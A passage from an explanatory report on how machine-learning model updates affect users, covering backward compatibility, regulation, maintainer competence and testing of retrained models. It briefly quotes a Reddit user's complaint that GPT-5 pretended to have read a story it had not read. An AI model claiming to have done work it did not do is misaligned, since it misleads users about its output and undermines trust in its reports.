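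Published incidents mostly involve faults that reached users, which makes automated tests look worse than they are. Suppose a company's updates contain 100 faults, its tests catch 95 before release, and users find four of the other five. The published incidents would then include the four faults that users found and none of the 95 that tests caught. To compare tests and users fairly, a company would also have to publish the faults it found before release, and few have a reason to do so.

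No one can calculate a failure rate from these cases, because the total number of updates is unknown. The closest figure comes from OpenAI, which said in May 2025 that it had made five major updates to GPT-4o in ChatGPT since launching it a year earlier. If the withdrawn update was one of the five, the observed rate is 20 per cent, but with so few updates the true rate could plausibly be anything from under 1 to about 70 per cent. This rate also covers only failures serious enough for OpenAI to withdraw the update, not smaller changes that users put up with or never noticed.

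## What happens to users when the system changes?

A user who has learned when a model tends to be right can make worse decisions after an update, even one that makes the model more accurate. Users learn from experience which answers to accept and which to check, and an update can introduce errors in cases they have stopped checking.

Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *Updates in Human-AI Teams*, studied this problem with a game and real records. A workshop version of the paper, *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams* (2019), introduces the problem with an imaginary doctor who decides which patients join a costly support programme when they leave hospital. Her model predicts with 95 per cent accuracy who will be readmitted. After a year, she has learned that she can trust it on elderly patients. The developer then installs a version that is 98 per cent accurate but makes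 errors on elderly patients.

Suppose a doctor sees 1,000 patients, 200 of them elderly. The old model makes 50 errors, all on younger patients, and she corrects them because she checks those cases herself. The new model makes 20 errors, all on elderly patients, and she accepts them because she doesn't check those cases. Her wrong decisions rise from none to 20, even though the new model makes fewer errors.

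### A game with an unreliable assistant

To test this, Bansal and colleagues hired workers on Mechanical Turk, a website where people do small tasks for pay. Each worker labelled a series of box-like objects as defective or not, with advice from a simulated assistant named Marvin. The worker could accept Marvin's answer or choose "compute", which always gave the right label but earned nothing. Accepting a right answer earned 4 cents and accepting a wrong one cost 16. The true labels were random, so workers could not get better at inspecting the objects. They could only learn to predict when Marvin would fail, which depended on visible features such as shape and colour. For example, Marvin might fail on blue squares.

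Marvin was right 80 per cent of the time at first. Over 100 objects, a worker who accepted every answer would earn nothing on average, gaining $3.20 from the 80 right answers and losing $3.20 on the 20 wrong ones. A worker who had learned the pattern of Marvin's errors could earn $3.20 by accepting only the right answers.

Each game had 150 objects, and an update halfway through raised Marvin's accuracy to 85 per cent. For one group of workers, the rule that described the errors stayed the same. A second group got a compatible update, which introduced no new errors (Marvin might now fail only on small blue squares). A third got an incompatible update, which introduced errors on objects that Marvin used to get right. The researchers compared all three groups with workers who got no update.

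The compatible update improved the joint performance of worker and assistant. After the incompatible update, workers scored lower than those who had kept the less accurate Marvin. Their scores fell at the update and then levelled off again as they learned the new pattern.

The change can cut a worker's earnings per 100 objects from $3.20 to 20 cents. This happens if all 15 of the new Marvin's errors fall among the 80 objects for which the worker has learned to accept its answers. Until the worker notices, the 65 right answers earn $2.60 and the 15 wrong ones cost $2.40. If the errors all fall among the 20 objects the worker already computes, earnings stay at $3.20 and can rise to $3.40.

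The game was designed to make patterns in the model's errors matter. A real model's errors may not follow a rule that anyone could learn, in which case an update would invalidate less of what users know. A doctor also knows medicine, and might recognise a bad recommendation that a Mechanical Turk worker could not judge. The experiment is good evidence that a more accurate model can make a team perform worse, but the loss in a hospital could be much larger or smaller.

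### The compatibility score

Bansal and colleagues define the compatibility score of an update as the share of cases the old model got right that the new one also gets right:

$$C = \frac{\text{cases that both models get right}}{\text{cases that the old model got right}}$$

If the old model got 9,000 cases right and the new one still gets 8,700 of them right, the score is 8,700/9,000, or 96.7 per cent. The other 300 are negative flips. The negative flip rate is the number of negative flips divided by the total number of cases, including those the old model got wrong.

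They measured the score by training a first model on 200 examples and a second on 5,000, and averaged the results over 500 runs.

| Prediction | Type of model | Old AUC | New AUC | Compatibility (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reoffending | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.72 | 72 |
| Reoffending | Neural network | 0.59 | 0.73 | 53 |
| Failure to repay a loan | Logistic regression | 0.72 | 0.77 | 66 |
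| Failure to repay a loan | Neural network | 0.70 | 0.80 | 63 |
| Death in hospital | Logistic regression | 0.68 | 0.77 | 40 |
| Death in hospital | Neural network | 0.71 | 0.84 | 76 |

The AUC rose every time, but the size of the gain did not predict compatibility. The two largest gains in the table, both for neural networks, came with compatibility scores of 53 and 76 per cent. Most models in service were trained on far more than 200 examples, so routine updates probably break fewer cases than the updates in the table. The two ResNet-18 networks that Yan and colleagues trained with different random starts had a compatibility score of about 91 per cent.

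An update can have a high score and still be bad for a particular user. In the example of the doctor, the new model is right about 930 of the 950 patients the old one got right, a score of 97.9 per cent, but the 20 it now gets wrong are all patients she no longer checks. Bansal and colleagues therefore also define local compatibility, which requires the new model to be right wherever the old one was right and the user trusted it. They acknowledge that this may be too difficult to measure when a system has many users, because a maintainer would have to know which answers each user accepts without checking.

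### Automation surprises

Aviation researchers had studied a similar problem in cockpits long before. In *Learning from Automation Surprises and "Going Sour" Accidents*, Woods and Sarter (1998) use the term "automation surprises" for situations in which an automatic flight system did something its pilots did not expect, or failed to do something they did expect. Pilots asked questions such as "What is it doing now?" and "How did I get into this mode?" A surprise might begin when a pilot pressed the right button in the wrong mode, or when the system changed mode by itself.

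Pilots usually noticed the misunderstanding when the aircraft did something odd, such as flying through the altitude where it should have levelled off. They rarely discovered it earlier from their displays, so they might have little time to recover. Most surprises had no serious consequences, because pilots' expertise made up for the clumsy design, but a few contributed to accidents.

According to Woods and Sarter, surprises are most likely when a system acts without an immediate instruction, its users have gaps in their understanding of it, and it gives them little feedback about what it is doing. The pilots' gaps mostly concerned equipment that had not changed since they learned to fly it. An update can also create gaps for users who had understood the system well.

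Feedback may also be worse than in a cockpit. A pilot can see the altimeter pass the target within seconds, and Tesla's drivers in 2021 felt their cars brake for no reason. The doctor in the example can learn that a prediction was wrong only from whether the patient returns to hospital over the following month.

Researchers still disagree about the remedy. Dekker (2019), in *Automation Surprise in the 21st Century*, distinguishes an approach that examines the individual operator's mind from one that examines how people and machines make sense of a situation together. The first would suggest correcting users' knowledge after an update, while the second would suggest redesigning the system so that users can see the change as they work. Woods and Sarter lean towards the second because they see these incidents as failures of coordination and object to blaming either the pilots or the automation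 alone.

### Can users tell that a model has changed?

Companies often update models without telling anyone, so users have to notice the change for themselves. In *What Lies Beneath?*, Mohanty, Lim and Luther (2023) tested whether users can do this. They asked 252 people to identify portraits from the American Civil War with the help of face recognition. In each of eight tasks, the program used either a 2017 or a 2021 Microsoft model, chosen at random, and participants were not told which. After every task but the first, participants judged whether the model was the same as in the previous task.

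The old model returned 378 possible matches on average and the new one 20, and participants could compare the number of results from both tasks on the screen. Even so, they judged correctly whether the model had changed in only 48.9 per cent of 1,764 comparisons, about the same as guessing. They reported a change in 57 per cent of the cases where the model had changed and in 62 per cent of those where it hadn't.

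Most tasks used a new portrait, which also affected the results, so participants may have mistaken the effect of a difficult photograph for a change of model. They were also beginners, with less basis for comparison than someone who has used one system every day for years. Participants did rate the new model as more accurate on average, so they responded to its quality without recognising that it was a different model.

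In most of the incidents described earlier, users found the fault before the company's tests did. This is consistent with the experiment, because a company with millions of users needs only a few of them to notice, and most of those faults were obvious. The many false reports of a change may help explain why Anthropic struggled in August 2025 to separate real complaints from the usual ones.

### When users know about the change and object

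In August 2025, OpenAI replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 as ChatGPT's default model. *Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) recounts that many users protested under the hashtag #keep4o, and that OpenAI temporarily restored the old model for paying customers. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (2026) cites OpenAI's notice of 29 January 2026 that it would retire GPT-4o in ChatGPT.

Some of the protest was about lost knowledge of the kind Bansal and colleagues studied. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (2026) describes users who had spent a long time learning GPT-4o's quirks, developing prompts for it and building their work around its answers. They felt its removal made this effort worthless, and found the new model less creative and less reliable for complex professional tasks. *Expectation, Backlash, Recovery, and Excitement* (2026), a study of Reddit posts, quotes someone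 who had valued GPT-4o's criticism of fiction and complained that GPT-5 "pretended to have read my story when it clearly hadn't".

*Empathy Is Not What Changed* explains the protest differently, as grief over a lost attachment rather than a rational judgement that the new model was less capable, since users had described GPT-4o as a companion or a substitute for a therapist. Both explanations may be right about different people. Posts under a protest hashtag come from those who were upset, so they can't show how many users were worse off or how long they took to adapt.

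### Announcing an update and showing its effects

Users who see an announcement at least learn that their old knowledge may no longer apply. But a notice of only "improved accuracy" would not have helped the doctor, who needed to hear about elderly patients, and it might have done harm by encouraging her to check less. Pareek et al. (2024) tested whether news of an upgrade, an apology, a denial or a promise to do better could restore people's trust after a model had made errors. A maintainer who wants users to be careful for a few weeks should therefore word the notice as a warning.

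Hatherley (2025), in *A moving target in AI-assisted decision-making*, considers a more detailed notice, an update card that lists changes in performance, training data and known limitations. He doubts that it would help much with individual decisions, because it describes the model in general. If the new version gives a different diagnosis from the old one for a similar patient, the card does not explain why, a problem he calls update opacity. Ordinary explanation tools don't solve it either, since they describe only how the current version reached its answer. Frequent updates would also make the cards impractical to write and tiring to read.

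One objection is that human experts and medical guidelines change their advice too, often without doctors knowing the reasons. Hatherley replies that a doctor can ask a colleague why the advice is different this time. He adds that unexplained changes cause trouble wherever they occur; for example, guidance on protective equipment kept changing early in the COVID-19 pandemic, which left doctors confused and distrustful.

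Showing users where the two versions behave differently seems more promising. Solomon, Amir and Ben-Porat (2025), in *Assessing Policy Updates*, had 280 people train a simulated agent to collect coloured balls and avoid lava on a grid. In each of five rounds, participants corrected the agent's moves, and the program then proposed an updated version. One group only received a notice of the update, which took effect automatically. The others watched the two versions side by side and decided whether to accept the new one. They saw either the grid they had just corrected, a random grid, or the grid on which the versions' scores differed most.

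When an update had made the agent worse across 18 test grids, participants who saw the grid they had just corrected chose the better version only 42.0 per cent of the time, even though they had been told that an update could do harm. Participants who saw the grid with the largest difference chose correctly 72.7 per cent of the time. Both groups were about equally satisfied with what they had seen (4.90 for the largest difference and 4.98 for the familiar grid, on a seven-point scale), so asking users which demonstration they like would not identify the more useful one.

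The participants were not experts and the task was simple. Solomon and colleagues also had a scoring rule for choosing which grid to show. A hospital could run the old and new versions of a system on stored cases and show doctors the cases on which the two disagree, but someone would first have to establish the right answers. A few striking cases could also give doctors a false impression of an update that is better overall.

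What users say about a system is a poor measure of what they will do. *The Belief Update Gate* (2026) found that people's stated beliefs about an AI system can change while their reliance on it stays the same. In an experiment reported in *Watch Out for Updates* (Wang and Yin, 2023), changing the explanations that came with a model's advice could affect people's trust and satisfaction but did not affect how readily they followed the advice. To find out whether a notice about a change has worked, a maintainer should count how often users accept wrong answers, not just ask whether they trust the system.

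### Relearning and delay

Users can relearn a system by working with it, but this takes longer when errors are rare or feedback is late. Suppose the doctor sees ten elderly patients a week, and the new model is wrong about one of them each week. Each outcome takes a month to become clear, so after two months she knows of about four errors. The workers in Bansal and colleagues' game, by contrast, learned the result after every object.

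Formal training could speed this up by letting users practise on past cases with known outcomes, including some that the new version gets wrong. In aviation, though, training managers told Woods and Sarter that they had less time than the new systems required, so they taught pilots the basic modes and left the rest to be learned in service. Better teaching methods tended to produce shorter courses rather than more skilled pilots. Training also goes out of date with the next update, so it suits a system that changes once a year better than one that changes every week.

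Combining several updates into one means users have to relearn the system less often, though each change may be larger. Waiting to combine them also leaves known errors in place, which is hard to defend if they endanger people. Developers could also keep the old version available for a while. Civil War Photo Sleuth, the website on which Mohanty and colleagues based their experiment, added its new face-recognition model alongside the old one in 2023 and let users switch between them. This suits tasks where users have time to compare results. It is riskier in a hospital, where two doctors might get different answers about the same patient without realising they were using different versions.

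### A compatible model or a more accurate one

Maintainers can also use training methods like those described earlier to keep more of the old model's correct answers in an update. Bansal and colleagues found that they could often gain some compatibility with little loss of performance, but that very high compatibility could make the new model noticeably worse. *Personalization in Human-AI Teams* (2020) improved this trade-off on average by fitting the update to individual users, though some variants of the method made the trade-off about 20 per cent worse for certain users. Giving users separate models would also make it harder for colleagues to compare what they have learned.

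The main objection to compatibility is that it could preserve old errors and hold back improvement. The score does not reward errors, because it counts only cases that the old model got right. A new model that keeps all 9,000 of the old model's correct answers and corrects all 1,000 errors scores 100 per cent. The risk comes from training methods such as plain distillation, which copy the old model's errors. Maintainers also have to calculate the score with current labels, so that keeping an old answer does not count as a success if a better treatment has made it wrong.

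The loss of accuracy is a more serious objection, because users eventually adapt to an incompatible model, while a less accurate one stays less accurate. Suppose a compatible update leads to 20 wrong decisions a month. A more accurate but incompatible one leads to 40 a month for three months while users relearn, and then to 10 a month. The more accurate model takes nine months to make up for the extra wrong decisions at the start. If the maintainer installs another equally disruptive update after six months, the model never makes up for them. Compatibility therefore matters more in a system that changes often.

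Compatibility does not help a user who accepts every answer, because that user's errors are the same as the model's. Before giving up any accuracy for compatibility, a maintainer should check whether users treat some kinds of answer differently from others.

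## Who may change a model, and what must they know?

An aircraft engineer needs a personal licence to release an aircraft to service after maintenance. American and European rules don't require such a licence to retrain a machine-learning model, even one used in a hospital or a nuclear power station. Regulators usually approve the change or the organisation that makes it, and the organisation decides which staff know enough to judge a new version.

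### One update and five kinds of knowledge

Suppose a power station uses a model to find cracks in X-ray images of welded pipes, and a human inspector examines the same images. A data scientist retrains the model on the past two years' images and tests both versions on 60 images of welds with known cracks. The old model finds 54 of the cracks and the new one finds 57.

The data scientist knows the model and its training data, and could correctly report that the share of cracks found has risen from 90 to 95 per cent. A statistician would compare the two models weld by weld. The new model found five cracks that the old one had missed, but missed two that the old one had found. If the models were equally good, chance would produce a split at least this uneven about 45 per cent of the time, so the test is very weak evidence of an improvement.

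The inspector knows how serious each crack is. Both of the newly missed cracks are in pipes that carry hot water at high pressure, where a crack can grow until the pipe fails. The five newly found ones are in drain pipes, where a leak would do little harm.

The technician who looks after the X-ray equipment knows that the station replaced half of its detectors last year. All 60 test images came from the new detectors, so nobody has tested the new model on images from the old ones, which are still in use.

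A safety engineer knows that the safety case, the documented argument that the plant is safe enough to operate, treats the model and the inspector as independent checks. If each independently misses 10 per cent of cracks, together they miss only 1 per cent. But the training labels came from the inspector's reports, so any crack he overlooked was labelled as a sound weld, and the new model may have learned to overlook the same kind. At worst, the two together would miss 10 per cent. The test can't reveal this, because the 60 known cracks are ones the inspector found.

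Training for any one of these jobs does not normally cover the other four. A data scientist could learn more statistics, and an inspector could learn how models work. But no course or examination could teach anyone that the detectors had been replaced, because that is a fact about one site.

### A new occupation or a shared job

Cummings (2023), in *Revising human-systems engineering principles for embedded AI applications*, wants a dedicated workforce for AI maintenance, especially for safety-critical systems such as those in transport and the military. These maintainers would look after databases, check the quality of data and models, and assess whether the data still fit a system's operating conditions. When they found a problem, they would work with testers to find out how it affects the rest of the system. They would probably also audit the documented data and models for bias and concept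 drift. In 2023, Cummings knew of no organised auditing across companies or agencies.

She argues, in part, that people make many unchecked judgements when they build a model. She cites a study of ten major datasets in which an average of 3.4 per cent of the labels were wrong. At that rate, about two of the 60 labels in the weld test would be wrong, so the two apparent new misses might be labelling errors in the test. She also cites her work with a colleague, which identified at least ten subjective decisions by developers that could affect a model's quality. No accepted standards existed for evaluating these decisions. A maintainer who takes over the model has to guess why the developers made them.

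Cummings's paper is a perspective without new data, and it does not specify what training these maintainers would need. If the same people maintain and audit a model, they are checking their own work, so an organisation would have to separate the two jobs. Cummings wants further tests after any "meaningful" change to the software, but says that somebody still needs to define that term. Regulators have the same difficulty when they decide which updates need approval.

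*Sustainable deployment of clinical prediction tools* (Davis, Embí and Matheny, 2024) describes four approaches to maintaining a clinical model and suggests which existing hospital staff might lead each. The informaticians in the table are specialists in clinical information systems.

| Approach | What it involves | Who leads | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| Preventive | Designing models that stay accurate when conditions change, or that keep learning | Data scientists, with clinicians | No design prevents all drift |
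| Preemptive | Looking out for planned changes, such as software upgrades or new guidelines, and adapting models first | Clinicians, informaticians and IT staff | It takes a lot of expert time, and many changes are not foreseeable |
| Responsive | Monitoring data and performance, and updating models when they deteriorate | Data scientists, with clinicians | The team may have to wait for enough new data |
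| Reactive | Investigating users' complaints | Clinicians, informaticians and IT staff | Patients may be at risk before anybody notices |

Hospitals have relied mainly on complaints, which Davis and colleagues would keep as a last resort. In a case like the mammography upgrade in Grampian, a preemptive team would ask before the upgrade which models use the images, while a responsive team would notice the jump in the recall rate afterwards. The preemptive team can do its job only if the hospital can reliably work out which models each planned change affects.

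Davis and colleagues also warn that automatic monitoring can trigger an update for a statistically significant change that does not matter clinically. Suppose a model predicts an average risk of 10 per cent, and 10.3 per cent of 100,000 patients turn out to have the disease. Chance alone would produce a gap this large only about one time in 600, so the monitoring program raises an alert, although correcting the model would change the treatment of very few patients. In a clinic with 300 patients, the same model would predict 30 cases, but 39 patients might have the disease. Chance would produce a gap of that size about 8 per cent of the time, so a program using the usual 5 per cent limit would not raise an alert. A data scientist who can calculate these figures still needs a clinician to judge which gap is dangerous.

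In the experiment by Bansal and colleagues, users who had learned when to rely on a model did worse after an update changed where it made errors. This casts doubt on one supposed advantage of Davis and colleagues' scheme. They expect that with good preventive and responsive work, users would hardly notice maintenance, which would help sustain their trust. A data scientist who leads an update therefore also needs to find out what users have learned to leave unchecked.

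The paper presents a framework but does not test it. Its four approaches assume that a hospital has data scientists, informaticians and clinicians with time to spare. Davis and colleagues acknowledge that small community hospitals will need practical advice on adapting the framework to their resources.

### Nuclear regulators on retraining and training

The Canadian Nuclear Safety Commission, the UK Office for Nuclear Regulation and the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission also recommend teams from several disciplines in *Considerations for Developing Artificial Intelligence Systems in Nuclear Applications* (2024). The paper's principles are not requirements or official guidance. The regulators warn that retraining can introduce new biases or cause overfitting, in which a model learns accidental features of its training data. They want maintainers to choose the data and evaluation methods carefully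 each time they retrain a model.

The regulators also discuss configuration management, which means recording exactly which parts make up an approved system and controlling every change to them. For a learned model, the parts include the parameters, the training data and the software packages used in training. They expect AI systems to need maintenance more often than other systems because of drift, and the tools also change quickly. A maintainer who retrains on the same data with a newer package may therefore get a different model, even if they meant to change nothing else.

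According to the regulators, no method yet exists to quantify the probability that an AI component will fail. The safety engineer in the weld example therefore has no established way to calculate the 10 per cent figure that the safety case needs for the model. One solution the regulators suggest is to limit the model's output with a conventional system. For example, if a separate controller keeps a pump between 40 and 60 per cent of full speed, and every speed in that range is safe, a badly retrained model can waste energy but can't make the pump run at a dangerous speed. The maintainer then needs to know less to make a safe change, though somebody still has to establish that the whole range is safe.

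Reactor operators can memorise the logic circuits they work with and quickly recognise when one is behaving wrongly, but they can't do this with a neural network. The regulators therefore suggest training people to identify AI failures, take over from the system and restore it afterwards. Since an AI system can change while in service, the training programme should be easy to adapt. The regulators also suggest keeping a minimum level of qualification for jobs in which AI assists people. These suggestions mainly concern plant operators, and the paper does not specify what someone who retrains the plant's models should know.

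### What an aircraft engineer's signature covers

European rules require engineers who want a full licence to certify work on airliners to pass written examinations, including one on human factors. They also need two to five years of practical experience, depending on earlier training. To sign for work on a particular type of large aircraft, they must have further training on that type and at least six months of maintenance work in the previous two years. When a job is finished, an authorised engineer signs a certificate of release to service to confirm that the staff did the work properly and followed the approved instructions.

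The licence does not allow the engineer to redesign a part. If an airline wants a different bearing, an approved design organisation has to specify it and classify the change as minor or major. A major change generally needs approval from the European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA). In its 2024 concept paper on machine learning, EASA discusses changes to AI in an approved aircraft as design changes and says they may need new classification criteria.

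On this view, retraining a model belongs to the design organisation. The engineer in the hangar installs the new version and signs for the installation, much as they would for a new bearing. But the hangar engineer still needs some knowledge of the model. For example, an engineer who replaces a camera must know whether a model depends on the camera's exact position.

A signature would also mean less for a retrained model than for a repair, because there is no drawing to compare the model with. The signer could certify that the maintainer used the approved data and procedure and that the model passed its tests, but not that every answer it gives is right. A signature is not a guarantee in ordinary maintenance either, since many of the engineers in Hobbs's report admitted to signing off tasks before they were complete.

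EASA's paper recommends that everyone involved in designing, producing and operating aviation systems that use AI should learn about its basic concepts, human factors and safety management. This includes instructors, examiners and inspectors. However, the specific provisions on competence and licensing concern users and end users. The paper mentions maintenance staff's signatures only as an example of how aviation reduces errors.

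The guidance is still changing. In June, EASA (2026) published a third version of the paper for comment. It adds techniques such as reinforcement learning, in which a system learns by trial and error from rewards. It also covers advanced automation, where the human user may be absent during the operation. The consultation ended on 12 August.

Binding rules are at an earlier stage. In November 2025, EASA published a proposal for general requirements in response to the European Union's AI Act. According to Halldale's *Navigating the Runway*, an article in the aviation training press, the proposal would not allow a certified system to keep learning while it operates. Maintainers would have to retrain it offline and introduce each new version through a controlled and documented process. Comments closed in March 2026, and EASA had not responded to them as of September, according to AVweb's *EASA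 Prepares for More AI in the Cockpit*. A second proposal will apply the general requirements to particular parts of aviation, so it is too early to know what they will mean for a licensed maintenance engineer.

The authorities that approve changes need varied expertise too. EASA (2026), in a paper for a September 2026 conference of Asian and Pacific aviation authorities, suggests that each authority set up a contact point or a group covering safety, operations, certification, data, cybersecurity, law and human factors. An inspector who understands only the software could approve the weld model above without noticing the problem with the detectors.

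### Approval for changes planned in advance

Regulators traditionally approve one fixed version of a product. If every new version of a model needed a fresh review, developers would probably retrain less often, and known errors would go uncorrected for longer. In 2022, the United States Congress therefore authorized the Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, to approve some changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan.

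The FDA's current guidance on these plans for AI products dates from December 2024, and the agency reissued it in August 2025. A plan has three parts:

- The description of modifications lists the specific changes that the manufacturer intends to make.
- The modification protocol explains how the manufacturer will collect data, retrain the model, evaluate the result and release the update.
- The impact assessment sets out the benefits and risks of each change, and of all the changes together, and explains how the protocol will control the risks.

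Suppose a manufacturer sells a model that finds collapsed lungs in adults' chest X-rays. Its plan might allow the company to retrain the model for new makes of X-ray machine. The protocol could require 2,000 images from each new make, labels from three radiologists, and a sensitivity of at least 92 per cent on images kept out of training. If the FDA approves the plan and a new version meets these conditions, the company can release it without another application. The company could not use the plan to extend the product to children, because the planned changes have to stay within the product's intended use.

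The plan depends on how well the manufacturer predicts the changes it will need to make. If the manufacturer foresees new makes of scanner but not a software upgrade on existing ones, the upgrade may call for a change that the plan does not describe. A hospital that upgrades its own scanner is not making one of the planned modifications, so it still needs someone to do the preemptive work that Davis and colleagues describe.

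The EU's AI Act has a similar rule for high-risk systems. Before such a system goes on sale or into use, its provider, usually the developer, must complete a conformity assessment, which establishes that the system meets the Act's requirements. A later change requires a new assessment if it is a substantial modification, meaning that the provider did not plan for it in the first assessment and that it either affects compliance with the requirements or alters the system's intended purpose. For systems that continue to learn in service, the Act exempts changes that the provider determined in advance and described in the technical documentation.

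This test can matter to an organisation that uses a system as well as to its developer. If the provider's assessment included a procedure for setting a threshold at each hospital, a change like the one in Grampian would count as planned. But if a hospital's data team changed the threshold on its own initiative and the system no longer met the Act's accuracy requirement, that could be a substantial modification, and the hospital would then take on the provider's legal duties. A cautious hospital might therefore avoid recalibrating, although the intensive-care researchers mentioned earlier expect local data teams to do it. How the wording applies is open to dispute, because almost any retraining changes a model's accuracy but not every change affects whether the model complies.

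The duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. An amendment that came into force on 27 July 2026 postponed them, according to the National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026). They will apply from 2 December 2027 to uses that the Act itself lists, such as recruitment, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products that other EU safety laws cover. With some exceptions, such as systems for public authorities, a high-risk system already on the market by the relevant date comes under these duties only if its design later changes significantly. Developers may therefore have a reason to delay useful updates to old systems.

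### What the rules ask of the maintainer

| Rule or guidance | Status | Competence of the person who changes the model |
|---|---|---|
| European aircraft maintenance licences | In force | Examinations, experience and recent practice, for installing approved parts and software |
| EASA's concept paper | Guidance, under revision | General training in AI, but no qualification for retraining |
| The three nuclear regulators' paper | Neither requirement nor guidance | A team from several disciplines, but nothing specific to retraining |
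| FDA change control plans | In use | No named qualification in the plan, but separate quality rules require competent staff |
| EU AI Act | High-risk duties from December 2027 | No qualification for retraining |

The FDA's quality rules have incorporated the international standard ISO 13485 since February 2026. Manufacturers must ensure that staff whose work affects quality are competent through education, training, skills and experience. Each manufacturer decides what competence means for someone who retrains a model. The AI Act requires user organisations to choose people with the necessary competence, training and authority to oversee a high-risk system, but overseeing its output is a different job from changing it. As adopted in 2024, the Act also requires staff to have a sufficient level of "AI literacy". Halldale mentions this requirement as a reason for flight schools to start training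 their staff. A general AI literacy course would not teach anyone to judge the weld model.

There is some justification for not requiring a licence to change a model. Licences work best where the same tasks recur for years, and the tools for training models change much faster than aircraft do. An examination also couldn't cover local facts, such as the replacement of the detectors. But a licence makes one person answerable for the work and requires recent practice, and the rules for retraining do neither.

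An organisation could get some of these benefits by naming a person to approve each aspect of an update. In the weld example, the inspector would sign for the types of crack in the test and the technician for the equipment. This works only if each person knows exactly what they are certifying. Otherwise, all five may sign because each assumes someone else has checked the difficult part.

### Should maintainers automate their own work?

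Using a program to retrain, test and install models avoids errors caused by forgetfulness or tiredness, such as failing to refit the calibrator or picking the wrong file. In the earlier example of an update with eight tasks and a 1 per cent chance of error in each, a program that performed six of the tasks perfectly would cut the share of faulty updates from about 8 per cent to about 2 per cent. However, a mistake in the program would recur in every update until somebody noticed it.

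AI coding agents, which write and change software with little supervision, could take over more of the work, including some that requires judgement. In 2026, Anthropic's newest model found a programming error in Claude Code that earlier reviews had missed. Anthropic already knew of the fault when it gave the model the code, so the case shows that an agent can help with a difficult diagnosis but not how reliably it would find an error that nobody suspected.

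The best-known argument for caution is *Ironies of Automation* (1983), in which the psychologist Lisanne Bainbridge discussed industrial plants where operators monitored automatic controls. Designers automate what they know how to automate and leave the rest to operators, who must then handle the most difficult situations without the daily practice that would prepare them. Bainbridge also pointed out that the first operators of an automated plant have skills from years of manual control that later generations will lack. The most reliable automatic systems may therefore need the most investment in training, because people rarely have to intervene.

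The argument seems to apply to maintainers too. Suppose three people look after ten models and update each model monthly. That makes 120 updates a year, or 40 per person. If a program handles 95 per cent of them, six remain, or two per person. These are the updates the program could not complete, for example because the labels contradict each other or a scanner has changed. A newcomer would have to learn the job from two unusual cases a year.

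Davis and colleagues see the same change as an advantage, arguing that automatic monitoring and updating would free data scientists to concentrate on the models that most need attention. Both views could be right, depending on what an organisation does with the time it saves. Maintainers who spend that time investigating difficult models may get more useful practice than before, but an organisation that cuts its team from three people to one loses much of what the other two knew.

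The operators Bainbridge had in mind may have minutes to prevent an accident, whereas a maintainer can often take the model out of service and spend days looking for the fault. Losing quick reactions therefore matters less for maintainers, but losing understanding still matters because extra time does not help someone who does not know where to look.

Recent evidence suggests that AI assistance can weaken this understanding. In an Anthropic study, *How AI Impacts Skill Formation* (2026), Shen and Tamkin had 52 programmers complete tasks with an unfamiliar software library and gave a randomly chosen group an AI assistant. On a quiz afterwards, the assisted group averaged 50 per cent and the others 67 per cent. The gap was largest on questions about finding errors in code, the skill someone needs to supervise an agent. The assisted group did not finish significantly faster. Participants who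 asked the assistant for explanations tended to do better than those who simply let it write the code. The experiment tested short-term learning of a new library, not whether experienced maintainers lose skills they already have.

Shome and colleagues describe another drawback, "oversight debt", which is the need for new checks once nobody watches the code run. An agent could write those checks, but it might overlook the same problem in both the checks and the code.

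EASA's conference paper suggests that an automated tool may need no formal qualification if people fully and independently verify everything it produces. If an organisation relies on the output in safety-related work without such verification, the paper suggests qualifying the tool to a standard that matches the risk. But verification can become less thorough over time. A team might introduce a retraining agent when its members can still check every step, and five years later approve the agent's updates without being able to explain them. The agent would still be exempt on paper, even though its output was no longer fully verified.

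In its 2024 paper, EASA asks applicants to assess whether an AI system will cause its users to lose skills, and to provide training if it will. The same assessment would make sense for maintainers. In the team of three, each person could carry out one routine update by hand every three months and compare the result with the program's. That would take 12 of the year's 120 updates and raise each person's practice from two updates a year to six. Working by hand would also bring back some of the slips that automation had removed, so the team should practise on a copy of the system and never put the manual version into service.

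## How can an update be tested and reversed?

No single test catches every error in an update, so careful teams run several checks on a new version before releasing it to everyone. These checks are weakest for rare failures and outcomes that take months to appear. Returning to the old version is a useful last resort, but it does not always restore the old behaviour.

### Comparing two recorded versions

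In the earlier hospital example, a model flags patients likely to deteriorate within a day. Before testing a retrained version, the maintainer records exactly what the old and new systems consist of, including the training data, code, model file, calibrator and threshold. A colleague can see from this record that the new model is about to go into service with the old threshold, but not whether the threshold was a good choice or whether the training labels are right.

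The list is longer for a language model. *Beyond the Parameter Monolith* (2026) includes the tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens), the index the system searches for documents, and the rules for when an answer stops.

The maintainer then runs both versions on the same stored patients and lists those on which they disagree. Suppose they disagree on 100 of 5,000 patients, and the new model is right about 60 of these and the old one about 40. McNemar's test uses only the disagreements, because a case that both models get right, or both get wrong, can't show which is better:

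$$z = \frac{60 - 40}{\sqrt{60 + 40}} = 2$$

If the models were equally good, a $z$ of at least 2 would occur by chance less than 3 per cent of the time, so the new model is probably better overall. In *Retrain, Alert, or Rollback?*, Sadeghian, Shafaei and colleagues (2026) use the same measure to decide whether a retrained model may replace the current one. They require a $z$ of only 1, which an equally good model would reach by chance about 16 per cent of the time.

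The 40 patients whom only the old model got right are negative flips. Training methods that reduce flips would leave fewer such patients, but someone would still have to check how ill they were. The comparison can't reveal errors that both versions make, or errors on kinds of patients who are absent from the stored cases.

### Hard cases, small groups and a second person

An overall improvement can hide a serious loss in a small group. Suppose the 5,000 patients include 50 pregnant women, and 10 of the 40 negative flips affect them. If the new model corrects none of the old model's errors for these women, accuracy for pregnant women falls by 20 percentage points while overall accuracy rises.

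Maintainers therefore test important groups separately and keep a collection of hard cases, such as every patient the old model is known to have missed. These regression tests catch the return of an old fault, but only in groups and cases that someone thought to include. Testing many groups also causes false alarms, just as monitoring many inputs does.

A second person then reviews the change. This can catch slips such as a wrong file or flipped labels, but not the side effects of a change that was made correctly. The reviewer should also rerun the tests on the recorded model file, because a different result would mean the record is incomplete.

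### Tests need maintenance too

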